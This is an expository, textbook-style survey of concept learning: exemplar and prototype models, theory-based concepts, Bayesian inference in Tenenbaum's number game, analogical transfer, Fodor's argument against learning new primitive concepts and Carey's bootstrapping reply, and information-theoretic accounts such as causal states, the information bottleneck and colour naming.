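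The same formula can explain why accuracy falls faster on practised items than on new ones. Forgetting makes stored examples harder to tell apart, which brings the multiplier closer to 1. In a case that Medin and Schaffer worked out, this cut predicted accuracy on a practised card from about 90 per cent to about 65, but on a new card only to 69.

Robert Nosofsky extended the model in the 1980s to features that vary continuously. In its simplest form, the similarity of items i and j is

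s(i, j) = exp(−c × Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|).

Here xᵢₘ is the value of item i on feature m, and wₘ is the attention the person gives that feature. The constant c is the person's sensitivity, or how steeply similarity falls as distance grows. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the formula reduces to Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule when each feature has two values. The attention weights add up to 1, as *Categorization* explains for two features, so attending more to one feature means attending less to the other.

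Someone remembers two edible and two poisonous mushrooms and finds a new one. The table shows how the new mushroom differs from each remembered one in cap width and darkness, both on ten-point scales. The fourth column weights width at 0.8 and darkness at 0.2, and the last column reverses the weights. Both columns use c = 1.

| Remembered mushroom | Difference in width | Difference in darkness | Similarity, attending to width | Similarity, attending to darkness |
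|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible, first | 1 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.033 |
| Edible, second | 2 | 5 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| Poisonous, first | 3 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Poisonous, second | 4 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.449 |

For a person attending to width, the distance between the new mushroom and the first edible one is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so their similarity is exp(−1.6), or 0.202. Adding up the similarities in each category gives 0.276 for edible and 0.115 for poisonous, so this person calls the new mushroom edible with probability 0.276/0.391, or 71 per cent. Someone with the same memories who attends to darkness calls it edible 6 per cent of the time.

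In this model, attention supplies the unequal weights that the ugly duckling theorem showed to be necessary. To test whether attention was more than an ad hoc adjustment, Nosofsky estimated the distances between items from one set of judgements, then used them to predict how people would sort the same items into categories in four different ways, allowing attention to stretch or shrink each dimension. Nosofsky (1988) reports that a curve in which similarity falls with the square of distance fitted these data better than the exponential, so the precise shape is open to argument. Later versions of the model learn the weights by adjusting them after each mistake, but a researcher still supplies the features to be weighted.

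Around 2000, J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that experiments like the one with nine cards favour memorising. The categories are tiny and overlap so much that an average helps little. Of Medin and Schaffer's 32 volunteers, 13 never completed a run without errors. With larger and more coherent categories, Smith and Minda found that prototypes described people's early choices better, while exemplars better described their later ones.

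### Explanations

In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Medin argued that similarity, whether to stored examples or to an averaged prototype, is too flexible to explain what makes a category coherent. Their best-known example is a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. Other guests conclude that he is drunk. They need not have seen a drunk person do this before, and few people would list it as a feature of drunkenness. But they know that alcohol impairs judgement, and that explains what he did. On this account, a concept belongs to a person's wider theory of how things work, and the theory determines which features matter.

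Michael Pazzani tested the effect of such knowledge in 1991. He showed people pictures of an adult or a child either stretching a balloon or dipping it in water, and the balloons varied in size and colour. Some participants learned a meaningless category called "alpha". Like Bruner's participants, they learned an "and" rule (small and yellow) more easily than an "or" rule (an adult, or a stretched balloon). Others predicted whether the person could inflate the balloon, and they found the "or" rule easier because they already knew that adults have stronger lungs and that stretching a balloon helps. A rule's complexity therefore predicts how hard it is to learn only if the learner has no idea why the rule should hold.

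Young children also rely on more than appearances. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman told four-year-olds one fact about a bird's heart and a different fact about a bat's, then asked which was true of another bird that looked more like the bat. Across many such sets of pictures, the children chose the fact about the same kind of animal about 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

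The weakness of this account is that it rarely specifies what the theory is. People can also learn to sort patterns of random dots, about which they can hardly have a theory. Even their theories of familiar things are often shallow. Many people think they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Murphy and Medin offered no equation like Nosofsky's for predicting how often a person will make a given mistake.

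### The number game

None of these accounts explains well how people learn so much from a handful of examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied this with a game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden concept. The player sees one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts and rates how likely it is to accept others.

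After seeing only 16, Tenenbaum's eight participants were unsure which other numbers the program would accept. They rated 8 as more likely than 9, and 17 as more likely than 87, but gave most numbers a middling chance. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepts only powers of two, even though "even numbers" fits all four examples just as well.

Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its *prior*, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true. If a concept h covers |h| numbers and the game picks n examples from it at random, with every number equally likely on each pick, the likelihood is (1/|h|)ⁿ.

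There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 and six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). One example therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, because four even numbers picked at random are very unlikely to all be powers of two. (Counting 1 as a power of two lowers the second ratio to about 2,600 to 1.)

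After people saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually on either side of the examples. The formula also accounts for this. "Numbers from 16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "numbers from 15 to 24" covers ten, so four examples favour the narrower range by only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4 to 1. Many similar ranges remain plausible, and a learner who averages their predictions will give ratings that fall smoothly. The same calculation can therefore produce both rule-like and similarity-like behaviour.

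Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A version that left out the size of hypotheses accounted for 74 per cent, and one that used only the smallest hypothesis accounted for 47 per cent. A similar model was even better at predicting how people extend a new word after hearing it applied to one or three toy dogs.

The preference for small hypotheses is not enough on its own. "All powers of two except 4 and 32" covers exactly the four numbers that the players saw, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times that of "powers of two". Yet nobody chooses it. Tenenbaum's model doesn't choose it either, because the 5,083 hypotheses he supplied include odd numbers, squares, multiples and ranges but no such arbitrary sets. "Grue" would be left out in the same way. The inductive bias is in the list of hypotheses and their priors. Since every hypothesis is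 on the list from the start, it is not obvious that such a learner could ever acquire a wholly new concept.

The calculation also depends on where the examples come from. If a player had picked the four numbers and the program had only accepted them, they would all be powers of two because the player chose them that way, and this would give no special support to the smaller concept.

### Comparing two cases

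Some concepts group things that look nothing alike. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied one such concept using a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys it without harming the tissue around it.

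Before trying the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a whole army would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. With a hint that the story might help, 76 per cent of them found at least the core of the ray solution, against 8 per cent of those who had read no story. A third group read about a general who splits up his army in the same way to stage an impressive parade. This story applied the same solution to a different problem, and 49 per cent of its readers succeeded.

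Most participants needed a hint to use a relevant story they had memorised. In another experiment, participants memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 solved the puzzle. Without the hint, only 3 out of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that just one of the three had noticed the connection.

According to Dedre Gentner's theory of *structural alignment*, people compare the two cases by matching things that play the same part, each with exactly one partner, so the fortress goes with the tumour and the soldiers with the rays. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that people prefer matches in which causes or other relations connect the parts. They then carry over whatever the new case lacks, which here is the idea of splitting the force. The comparison makes the shared structure easier to notice, and people may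 keep it as a *schema*, an abstract pattern without the soldiers and rays.

The two stories do not match exactly. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would harm the army, whereas the rays would harm the tissue. The two problems match only after the solver drops that detail and keeps something more general, such as "full force along one path is ruled out".

Locke's account lacked a rule for choosing which similarities to keep. In Gentner's theory, people favour relations that belong to a connected system and drop isolated similarities. But they have to represent the causes in each case before they can line up the cases.

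In Gick and Holyoak's (1983) *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, participants solved the puzzle more often after reading two relevant stories than after reading one. According to Holyoak and Koh's (1987) *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, one group read the fortress story and a story about putting out a fire from several sides, and wrote down how they were alike, while the comparison group read one relevant story and one irrelevant one. The group with two relevant stories did better both before and after a hint, according to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989). Adding a statement of the general principle to a single story had helped little. Participants who described the shared principle best also solved the puzzle most often, though people who are good at one may simply be good at the other.

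Surface resemblance still has a large effect on what comes to mind. Holyoak and Koh gave students a puzzle about using lasers to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb, where a laser at full strength would break the glass. Among students whose textbook had covered the ray puzzle several days earlier, 81 per cent solved it without a hint, compared with 10 per cent of other students. Lasers resemble X-rays much more closely than soldiers do. According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), the best-established remedy is to have learners compare examples while studying them.

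### Common ground and open disputes

Each of these accounts needs a way to weight features unequally. A definition gives full weight to a few features and none to the rest. Nosofsky's attention weights can do the same, since a person who attends only to width will sort mushrooms almost as if following a rule about width. Murphy and Medin's theories explain why some features get more weight, and Tenenbaum's priors set the weights before the learner sees any examples.

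The data have not settled whether people store a summary. In the 1990s Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire found that patients with amnesia could sort new dot patterns about as well as other people, but were much worse at recognising the patterns they had studied. This looks like strong evidence that a summary can survive the loss of the examples, but Nosofsky and Johansen argue that one store of examples could produce both results. If amnesia lowers sensitivity (c in the formula), memories become too blurred to tell an old pattern from a slightly different new one, but stay clear enough to tell one broad group from another.

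Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object midway in size between a large coin and a pizza. They judged it more similar to the coin but more likely to be a pizza, since coins come in fixed sizes. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman later found that the two judgements differed only under particular conditions, including when people had to think aloud. Nosofsky and Johansen again reply that similarity itself changes with the task, because attention does. A model that can change both attention and sensitivity can fit many results, which makes it hard to refute. Its predictions are more informative when researchers fix part of the model in advance from a separate task, as Nosofsky did with the distances between items.

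The same dispute arises over the ray puzzle. Reading two stories may help people because they extract a schema from them, or because two memories give them two chances of being reminded. The schema explanation does not easily account for the people who read a single story and were told the principle. They had the abstraction in words, but most of them still failed to use it.

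## Can a wholly new concept be learned?

Tenenbaum's model of the number game starts with all its hypotheses. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that every learner is in the same position. On his view, people can learn from experience which of their concepts a new word stands for, but they can't learn a new concept unless they can build it from old ones.

### Fodor's argument

Suppose an experimenter teaches someone the invented word "flurg" by pointing to examples. The learner guesses that flurgs are green triangles and checks the guess against more examples. To make the guess, the learner must already have the concepts "green" and "triangle". Now suppose the word is "red" and the concept "red" has no simpler parts. The only exactly correct guess is that red things are red, which nobody can make without already having the concept "red".

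The general argument goes as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and to confirm one of them from experience.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only from concepts it already has, joined by logical words such as "and", "or" and "not".
3. A concept is *primitive* if no combination of other concepts defines it.
4. So the correct hypothesis about a primitive concept must contain that very concept.
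5. So anyone who can test the hypothesis already has the concept, and nobody can learn a primitive concept.

This conclusion would be easy to accept if only a few concepts were primitive, such as those of simple colours and shapes. But Fodor thought that most concepts expressed by single words are primitive, because attempts to define them nearly always fail. For example, "a device that mixes air and fuel for an engine" doesn't define "carburettor", since a broken carburettor mixes nothing and some fuel-injection systems do the same job. If the concept has no definition, then it is primitive and must be innate rather than learned. The developmental psychologist Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, puts the number of such concepts at over 500,000, based on the number of words in the Oxford English Dictionary that have no smaller meaningful parts.

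Fodor thought that experience could trigger a concept such as carburettor without teaching it, and he did not believe that babies already think about carburettors. *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2021) describes his later view as milder. On that view, people may acquire many concepts after birth, but not by learning, because learning has to be rational and the only rational process available is circular.

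Replacing definitions with prototypes doesn't avoid the problem. A learner who stores a typical dog as something that barks and wags its tail still needs concepts of barking and tails. Carey points out that the exemplar and theory accounts usually rely on step 2 as well. Avoiding Fodor's conclusion therefore requires showing that people can get concepts either without testing hypotheses or without combining old concepts.

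### Learning without hypotheses

Some animals learn without testing hypotheses. Indigo buntings migrate by the stars, and natural selection could not have built in a picture of the North Star, because different stars take over that position over thousands of years. Young birds watch the night sky turn and remember the stars around its centre. In a planetarium, Stephen Emlen made the sky turn around a different point, and the birds later treated that point as north. Carey argues that the birds have a mechanism that takes in a rotating sky and stores one result, without considering a range of possible norths and choosing among them.

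She thinks people acquire many concepts of kinds in a similar way. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can store what it looks like and form a concept of whatever is the same kind of thing as that animal. No definition is involved, and almost any belief about kangaroos can change later, including the belief that they are a new kind. (The first one might have been a mutant raccoon.)

Meeting a kangaroo adds something that older concepts could not supply. A defender of Fodor can reply that "same kind as that animal" combines the older concepts "same", "kind" and "that", but those concepts don't pick out kangaroos until there is a kangaroo to point at. A description such as "large hopping animal with a pouch" would also fit some wallabies. The same argument works fairly well against Fodor on carburettors, since a mechanic can point to one, but it doesn't help with the number seven,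 which isn't a kind of object.

### How children learn what "seven" means

Carey's main example of a new concept is a number. In her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, she credits infants with two innate systems for quantity. One keeps a separate mental marker for each object in a set of up to three. Infants who watch crackers go into two buckets use these markers to choose which bucket to crawl to. The system represents three objects with three markers and has no symbol for "three". The other system represents roughly how many things are in a set, large or small. It distinguishes sets by their ratio, so 10 and 20 are easier to tell apart than 10 and 11. Toddlers also learn the difference between "a dog" and "dogs", but none of these resources can represent exactly seven.

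Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" while touching one object for each word. At first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Carey calls it a *placeholder structure*, a set of symbols that get their meaning only from their relations to one another.

Psychologists test which number words a child understands by asking the child for different numbers of toys from a pile, a task called Give-a-Number. Young two-year-olds, whom researchers call "one"-knowers, give one toy when asked for one, and more than one when asked for two, three or five. Seven to nine months later they can also give two toys when asked, and then they learn "three" and then "four". At about three and a half, after reciting the list of number words for a year and a half or more, they work out how to use counting to produce any number on it. Carey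 reports that a child who is a "two"-knower in one task is a "two"-knower in others, such as saying how many objects there will be after someone adds one.

Carey calls the process that produces this change *Quinian bootstrapping*, after Quine. Suppose a "three"-knower counts three spoons and finishes on "three", the word she already uses for sets of that size. The same thing happens with one spoon and with two. She can now match the order of the words to the order of the set sizes: "two" comes right after "one" in the list, and a set of two is a set of one with an item added. She concludes that each word on the list stands for one more item than the word before it. "Five" then means one more than four, and two further steps give her the meaning of "seven".

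On this account, "seven" gets its meaning partly from its place in the list, and the child does not define it in terms of any symbols that infants have. Studies of people without a list suggest that the list is essential. The Pirahã of Amazonia have no counting words, and some deaf people grow up among people who count but have no access to a count list. Carey reports that neither group shows any sign of representing large numbers exactly. In *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, Carey and Barner (2019) also argue that children begin with the small-set system, contrary to the widely held view that number concepts grow out of the approximate system.

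The induction itself is harder to observe than the knower levels. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey accepts evidence that, before they master counting, some children know that later number words mean larger numbers. She maintains that only children who have mastered counting know that adding one item means moving to the next number word. But Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner reported in 2012 that many children who pass Give-a-Number still don't know this for all the numbers they can count to. So children may learn this gradually along the count list, not all at once.

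### A computer program and a parrot

Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman showed in 2012 that a program could go through similar stages by the method Fodor described. It starts with the count list, concepts of sets with one to four members, and a powerful logic. It tries combinations of these, and after more than 11,000 hypotheses it finds a rule that works for every word up to "ten". If the set has one member, the rule gives the answer "one". Otherwise it removes a member, finds the word for what is left, and moves to the next word on the list. Given three toys, the program removes one and then another, reaches "one", and steps forward twice to "three".

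The order of the knower levels therefore can't show by itself that children do anything beyond testing hypotheses. Carey objects that nobody has shown that two-year-olds have so much logic, and that the designers gave the program just 15 building blocks, nearly all relevant to the problem. A child has many other concepts to combine, so the number of possible hypotheses would soon become unmanageable. Knowing "two" also plays no part in learning "seven" in the program, whereas in Carey's account the first few number words make the analogy possible.

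Carey also cites a study she did with Irene Pepperberg on Alex, a grey parrot that Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years. Alex could say how many objects were in a set of up to six, and could name the written numerals 1 to 6. Pepperberg spent about a year teaching him to name the numerals 7 and 8, then taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. He had never heard anyone use these two names for sets of objects. When experimenters showed him three sets of coloured blocks and asked which colour was seven, or eight, he was right 11 times out of 12, compared with about four if he had been guessing.

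From what Alex had been told, 7 could have meant any number above six. He assumed it meant one more than six, and nobody told him whether he was right, so he could not have used feedback to confirm a hypothesis. This is good evidence against step 1 of Fodor's argument but weaker evidence against step 2, because Alex may already have been able to represent a set of seven and needed only to attach a name to it.

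### Rey: the child must already understand the conclusion

Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, doubts that bootstrapping produces new concepts. A child who concludes that each number word means one more than the last has to understand that conclusion. An analogy between two orders doesn't help a child who can't grasp what they have in common. And since infinitely many rules fit the first three or four words, some as odd as "grue", the child needs a way to state the right rule and prefer it. Rey infers that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power that Carey wants it to explain.

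He distinguishes concepts that a child *possesses*, meaning the child could come to use them, from *manifest* concepts, which the child can use now. Bootstrapping may make a possessed concept manifest, so a concept can be both innate and learned.

Carey replies that possession in this sense is trivial, because anyone who comes to use a concept must have been able to come to use it. She also denies that the child needs a general rule about numbers beforehand. The child can notice that three is one more than two by comparing small sets, which infants can do. The child concludes only that if counting a set ends at a certain word, counting it after someone adds an item will end at the next word.

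The second reply addresses Rey's claim that the child needs the idea of an endless series before the analogy can work. But even the modest conclusion applies to every word on the list, so the child must have some way of thinking about "any word" and "the next one". Carey admits she doesn't know what logic children are born with. Frege showed that arithmetic follows from a sufficiently strong logic plus one principle, that two sets have the same number of members if their members can be paired off exactly. If infants turned out to have both, Carey says, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases what a child's mind can express. She thinks this is unlikely, partly because logicians took some 2,000 years to find a way to derive arithmetic like this.

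### Rips: the induction doesn't lead to the integers

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) accept that children may draw Carey's conclusion, but deny that it gives them the whole numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the list as far as "nine" and understand "one", "two" and "three". Both conclude that the next word in the list means one more. Fran then learns to count as other children do, but Jan's parent teaches her that after "nine" comes "none", then "one" again. Whenever someone adds a cookie to the plate, Jan moves to the next word, so she follows the rule as well as Fran does, yet she has only ten numbers, which repeat in a cycle.

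However, "the next word" has no meaning beyond the end of the memorised list, so the twins' conclusion implies nothing about what follows "nine". In Goodman's riddle about "grue", by contrast, a reasoner has to choose between two definite predictions.

One reply is that Jan changed the rules, since "one" used to mean exactly one and now also means eleven. In *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008) therefore describe another system, in which the words up to "nine" always keep their meaning and the count returns to "ten" after "nineteen".

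| Cookies on the plate | Fran | Jan | Circle starting at "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | three | three | three |
| 9 | nine | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none | ten |
| 11 | eleven | one | eleven |
| 20 | twenty | none | ten |
| 21 | twenty-one | one | eleven |

Real children sometimes invent such systems. A six-year-old told an interviewer that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. When told there was a number after that, the child answered, "Well, I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't."

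Carey agrees that a child who has worked out the first ten or so words does not yet have the general concept of a whole number. Discovering that there is no highest number comes later and takes more bootstrapping. So the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In the last column of the table, "seven" means exactly seven, so the induction can give a child that concept even though it doesn't determine the rest of the number system. But Carey still has to explain how children come to understand that the list never ends or repeats, which the induction about the next word can't explain.

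In *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008) question the link between infants' abilities and later mathematics. In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, Carey (2008) criticizes them for denying that the early systems are even precursors of number concepts, and thinks they misunderstand what a precursor is.

### Deigan: thinking a thought by luck

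Deigan accepts that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, but still thinks Fodor's argument fails. Fodor assumes that anyone who considers a hypothesis about magnetic things is able to think about magnetic things, and so has the concept. But people sometimes do things they are not able to do. A terrible golfer may hit a hole-in-one because the ball bounces off a tree and the wind catches it. Someone who draws ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000 had no ability to draw that particular ball.

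Deigan applies this to a program by Tomer Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum that learns theories of magnetism. Its grammar for writing theories includes rules for adding new classes of object. The program starts with a random theory, changes a random part, and compares how well the two versions explain its observations. It keeps the better one, though early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

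A child who learns in this way might at first believe that there are only magnets, which attract one another, and objects that attract nothing. The child then sees paper clips stick to a magnet but not to one another. A random change to the child's theory adds a third class, magnetic objects, and the child keeps the new theory because it fits better. The child first thought of magnetic objects by luck, but can now do so whenever a paper clip turns up. Deigan concludes that the child has learned the concept by testing a hypothesis, without having had it before.

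Deigan argues that the program builds each theory at the moment it needs it. In the same way, English speakers can produce a sentence without having stored it beforehand. This is a convincing answer to the objection that the hypothesis must have been in the child's mind already, as ball 58 must be in the bag before anyone can draw it. A learner therefore need not start with a complete list of hypotheses like the one in Tenenbaum's number game.

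Testing the hypothesis is harder to attribute to luck, because the child has to use the new class to make predictions. Deigan compares this to a bad golfer whose ball lands by luck a foot from the hole. He can sink the putt, but he isn't able to play the hole that well from the tee. The comparison works only if the child would lose the idea unless the evidence confirmed it. Deigan allows that some learners might be able to think a thought again as soon as they have had it once. They would acquire the concept through the random change, before any test, and Fodor could say that they had acquired it without learning it.

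The grammar also limits how new the concept can be. "Attracted by magnets but not by others of its own class" combines ideas of attraction, magnets and negation that the program could already express. Ullman and colleagues concede that Fodor is right in this sense, since every theory the program could reach was available to it from the start. Deigan thinks they concede too much. But combining existing ideas in a new way still doesn't add a new basic idea to the grammar.

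### What a mind could express and what it has built

Suppose a learner has just two concepts of number, "one" and "one more than". It can build a representation of seven by starting with "one" and applying "one more than" six times, even if it has never counted past three. A learner without "one more than" or an equivalent has no means of building that representation, however long it tries.

Fodor's argument is about what learners have the means to express. If they could only test combinations of concepts they already had, learning would never widen that range, and Rey is right that data on when children start to use a concept can't refute this. The argument is much weaker as an account of which concepts a newborn has. Deigan's reply shows that a learner may have the means to construct a concept without having the concept itself. When a concept has no definition, such as that of a kangaroo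 or a carburettor, meeting an example can give the learner a concept that combining others can't, and this does widen the range of what they can express.

The counting studies are mainly evidence about which number concepts children have built. They show that children acquire exact numbers above four late, and that a memorised list of words probably plays a large part. Whether the list also lets children express something they couldn't express before depends on the logic they are born with, which nobody has yet established. Rips's twins don't settle that question, since a child might get from "seven" to the endless series through either innate principles or further learning.

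A learner can reason only with the concepts it has built. A two-year-old asked for seven toys hands over a random handful, even if the logic the child was born with is strong enough to define seven.

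## Good for prediction: keeping the information that matters

Some concepts are more useful than others, and usefulness is easiest to define exactly when the goal is prediction. Suppose someone wants to predict Y, such as whether it will rain today, from X, a detailed record of the morning's weather. A summary T of X is *sufficient* if every outcome has the same probability given T as given X, so that T predicts Y as well as the full record does.

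### Merging cases with the same forecast

Suppose mornings come in four equally likely kinds, A, B, C and D. The chance of rain is 0.9 on mornings of kinds A and B, and 0.1 on mornings of kinds C and D. The overall chance of rain is one half, so someone who knows nothing about the morning has 1 bit of uncertainty about rain. Someone who knows which kind of morning it is has 0.47 bits left. The kind of morning therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about rain, and recording the kind takes 2 bits.

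| Grouping | Storage (bits) | Information about rain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D all apart | 2 | 0.53 |
| A with B, C with D | 1 | 0.53 |
| A with C, B with D | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C together, D apart | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| all together | 0 | 0 |

Grouping A with B halves the storage and loses no information about rain, because a group's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, and the average of 0.9 and 0.9 is still 0.9. Grouping A with C uses the same storage, but both groups now have a forecast of 0.5, so knowing the group doesn't help predict rain.

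The same reasoning works for any number of cases. Merging all the cases that have the same forecast, and no others, gives the smallest sufficient summary. Any further merging averages different forecasts, which loses information. No summary of the record can contain more than 0.53 bits of information about rain, because processing the record cannot add any.

### Causal states

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young applied this idea in 1989 to processes that unfold over time. Imagine a town where the day after a wet day is always dry, and the day after a dry day is equally likely to be wet or dry. There are 144 possible weather records for the last ten days. For predicting any future sequence of days, these records fall into two groups, because all those that end on a dry day give the same forecast and all those that end on a wet day give another.

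Crutchfield and Young called such groups *causal states*. Two pasts s and s′ belong to the same causal state if and only if

P(future = f | past = s) = P(future = f | past = s′)

for every possible future f, however long. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no summary of the past predicts better than the causal states do, and that none of the equally good ones needs less memory. They also proved that the best summary is unique, apart from pasts that have zero probability. Their proofs assume a stationary process, which means that the probabilities do not change with the date.

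They measure the memory by the entropy of the states, which they call the *statistical complexity*. In the imaginary town, two thirds of days are dry, so the statistical complexity is 0.92 bits. For a fair coin it is zero, even though the tosses are completely random, because earlier tosses don't change the forecast and all pasts therefore belong to one state. A strict alternation of wet and dry days needs 1 bit, although it is fully predictable once the observer knows whether today is wet or dry.

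An observer who has just arrived may not know the current state. In this town, one day's weather is enough to reveal it, but other processes require a longer record. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the theory to rows of interacting magnetic spins and uses extra "transient" states to describe this start-up period. The process passes through these states and never returns to them.

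The name "causal state" is too strong, because Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in what they admit is an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event follows another with a fixed probability. Knowing the causal state doesn't tell anyone what would happen if they interfered with the system.

### Giving up some accuracy

The requirement that merging lose no information is too strict for most real data. If the chance of rain were 0.90 on A mornings and 0.89 on B mornings, a sufficient summary would have to keep them separate, even though merging them would save half a bit of storage and lose only about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about rain. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, notes that most probability distributions have no exact minimal summary of this kind.

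Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* allows some loss. It looks for the summary that minimises

I(X; T) + β E[d(X, T)].

X is the original case and T is its summary. The *rate*, I(X; T), is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits the summary needs. The *distortion*, d(x, t), is the penalty for describing case x by summary t, and E means the average over all cases. β is the number of extra bits of storage a user would accept to reduce the penalty by one unit. In a compressed photograph, for example, d might be the squared difference in brightness between the original and the copy.

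Someone has to choose d, and that choice determines which details matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, call this "an arbitrary feature selection". Their example is recorded speech. We don't know which properties of the sound wave a listener's brain uses, so we can't write down the correct penalty for distorting it. But a researcher may well have a transcript, and can then look for a summary of the sound that keeps as much information as possible about the transcript. If the goal is to identify the speaker, the speaker's name replaces the transcript, and the best summary of the same recording will be different.

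The *information bottleneck* puts this into the objective. It minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where Y is the variable that matters, such as the transcript, and I(T; Y) is the information that the summary keeps about it. One bit about Y is now worth β bits of storage. When β is 0, the best summary puts everything in one group. As β grows without limit, the best summary approaches the smallest sufficient one, as Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, point out. They add that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had arrived at the same grouping in the 1970s while trying to say what makes an explanation scientific.

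For the four mornings, a single group scores 0 and the two like pairs score 1 − 0.53β. At β = 1 the single group wins, because information about rain isn't weighted heavily enough to offset the information in the label. At β = 2 the pairs win, with a lower score of −0.06. A fuzzy grouping that puts each morning in the wrong pair about 5 per cent of the time, at random, does better still at the same β. Its label carries only 0.70 bits about the kind of morning but keeps 0.41 bits about rain, for a score of −0.12.

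Tishby and colleagues proved that the best summaries always have this form:

p(t | x) = p(t) × 2^(−β D(x, t)) / Z(x).

The left side is the probability of giving case x the label t, p(t) is how common the label is overall, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for x add up to 1. D(x, t) measures how far the label's forecast is from the case's own:

D(x, t) = Σ p(y | x) log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y | t)],

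with the sum running over the outcomes y. Describing an A morning by a label whose forecast is 0.5 gives D = 0.53 bits, while a label whose forecast is 0.9 gives zero. D plays the part that d plays in rate-distortion theory, but nobody has to choose it, because it follows from the choice of Y. The formula also resembles Nosofsky's for similarity, except that distance here depends only on what the cases predict, not on features that a researcher picks.

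A computer finds the groups by starting with a guess, calculating each label's forecast, reassigning the cases by the formula, and repeating the last two steps. The procedure converges, though not always on the best answer. It also needs a value for β. Shalizi and Crutchfield call both that value and the fixed rate of exchange between storage and accuracy ad hoc. They think that the bottleneck suits practical compression and that causal states are better for describing how a natural process works.

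### Colour words

Some languages have a few broad colour terms and others, like English, have many. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues tested whether these naming systems are good bottleneck summaries. Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They added similar data for English.

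In their model, a speaker looks at a chip and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred. It is a bell-shaped spread of probability around the chip in CIELAB, a standard map of colour on which nearby colours are ones that people find hard to tell apart. A good vocabulary minimises

I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where M is the speaker's idea, W the word and U the colour. The first term is the vocabulary's complexity and the second its accuracy. For each level of complexity, the researchers could calculate the highest accuracy that any vocabulary could reach, including vocabularies that nobody has ever spoken.

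All the languages came close to this limit, with values of β only slightly above 1 (1.03 on average). At that point on the curve, an extra bit of complexity adds the most accuracy. Small differences in β accounted for much of the difference between languages with few colour terms and those with many.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether almost any sensible vocabulary would come close to the limit. They shifted each language's map of colour terms around the colour circle to create 39 imaginary variants. The real system came closer to the limit than all its variants in 93 per cent of the languages, and closer than most of them in the rest. This is good evidence that the position of the boundaries matters, though the test doesn't cover every kind of system that people might have invented.

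The bottleneck model also explains why speakers of one language disagree about what to call some chips. An older efficiency model, which assumed sharp boundaries, predicted the most common name for each chip about as well but was much worse at predicting the full spread of names. As with the mornings, a fuzzy boundary can save storage while losing little of the information that matters.

The fit isn't perfect. As β rises, the model's first new category is yellow, but the languages with the simplest systems have terms for black, white and red, and no dominant yellow. The researchers also used the naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour, which risks circularity, so they tested the estimate on languages they had left out of it. When they assumed instead that all colours come up equally often, the average loss of efficiency rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, but the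 predicted naming patterns matched the real ones much less closely. The finding of near-optimal efficiency is therefore more robust than the predictions of exact category shapes, which depend more on what people are assumed to talk about.

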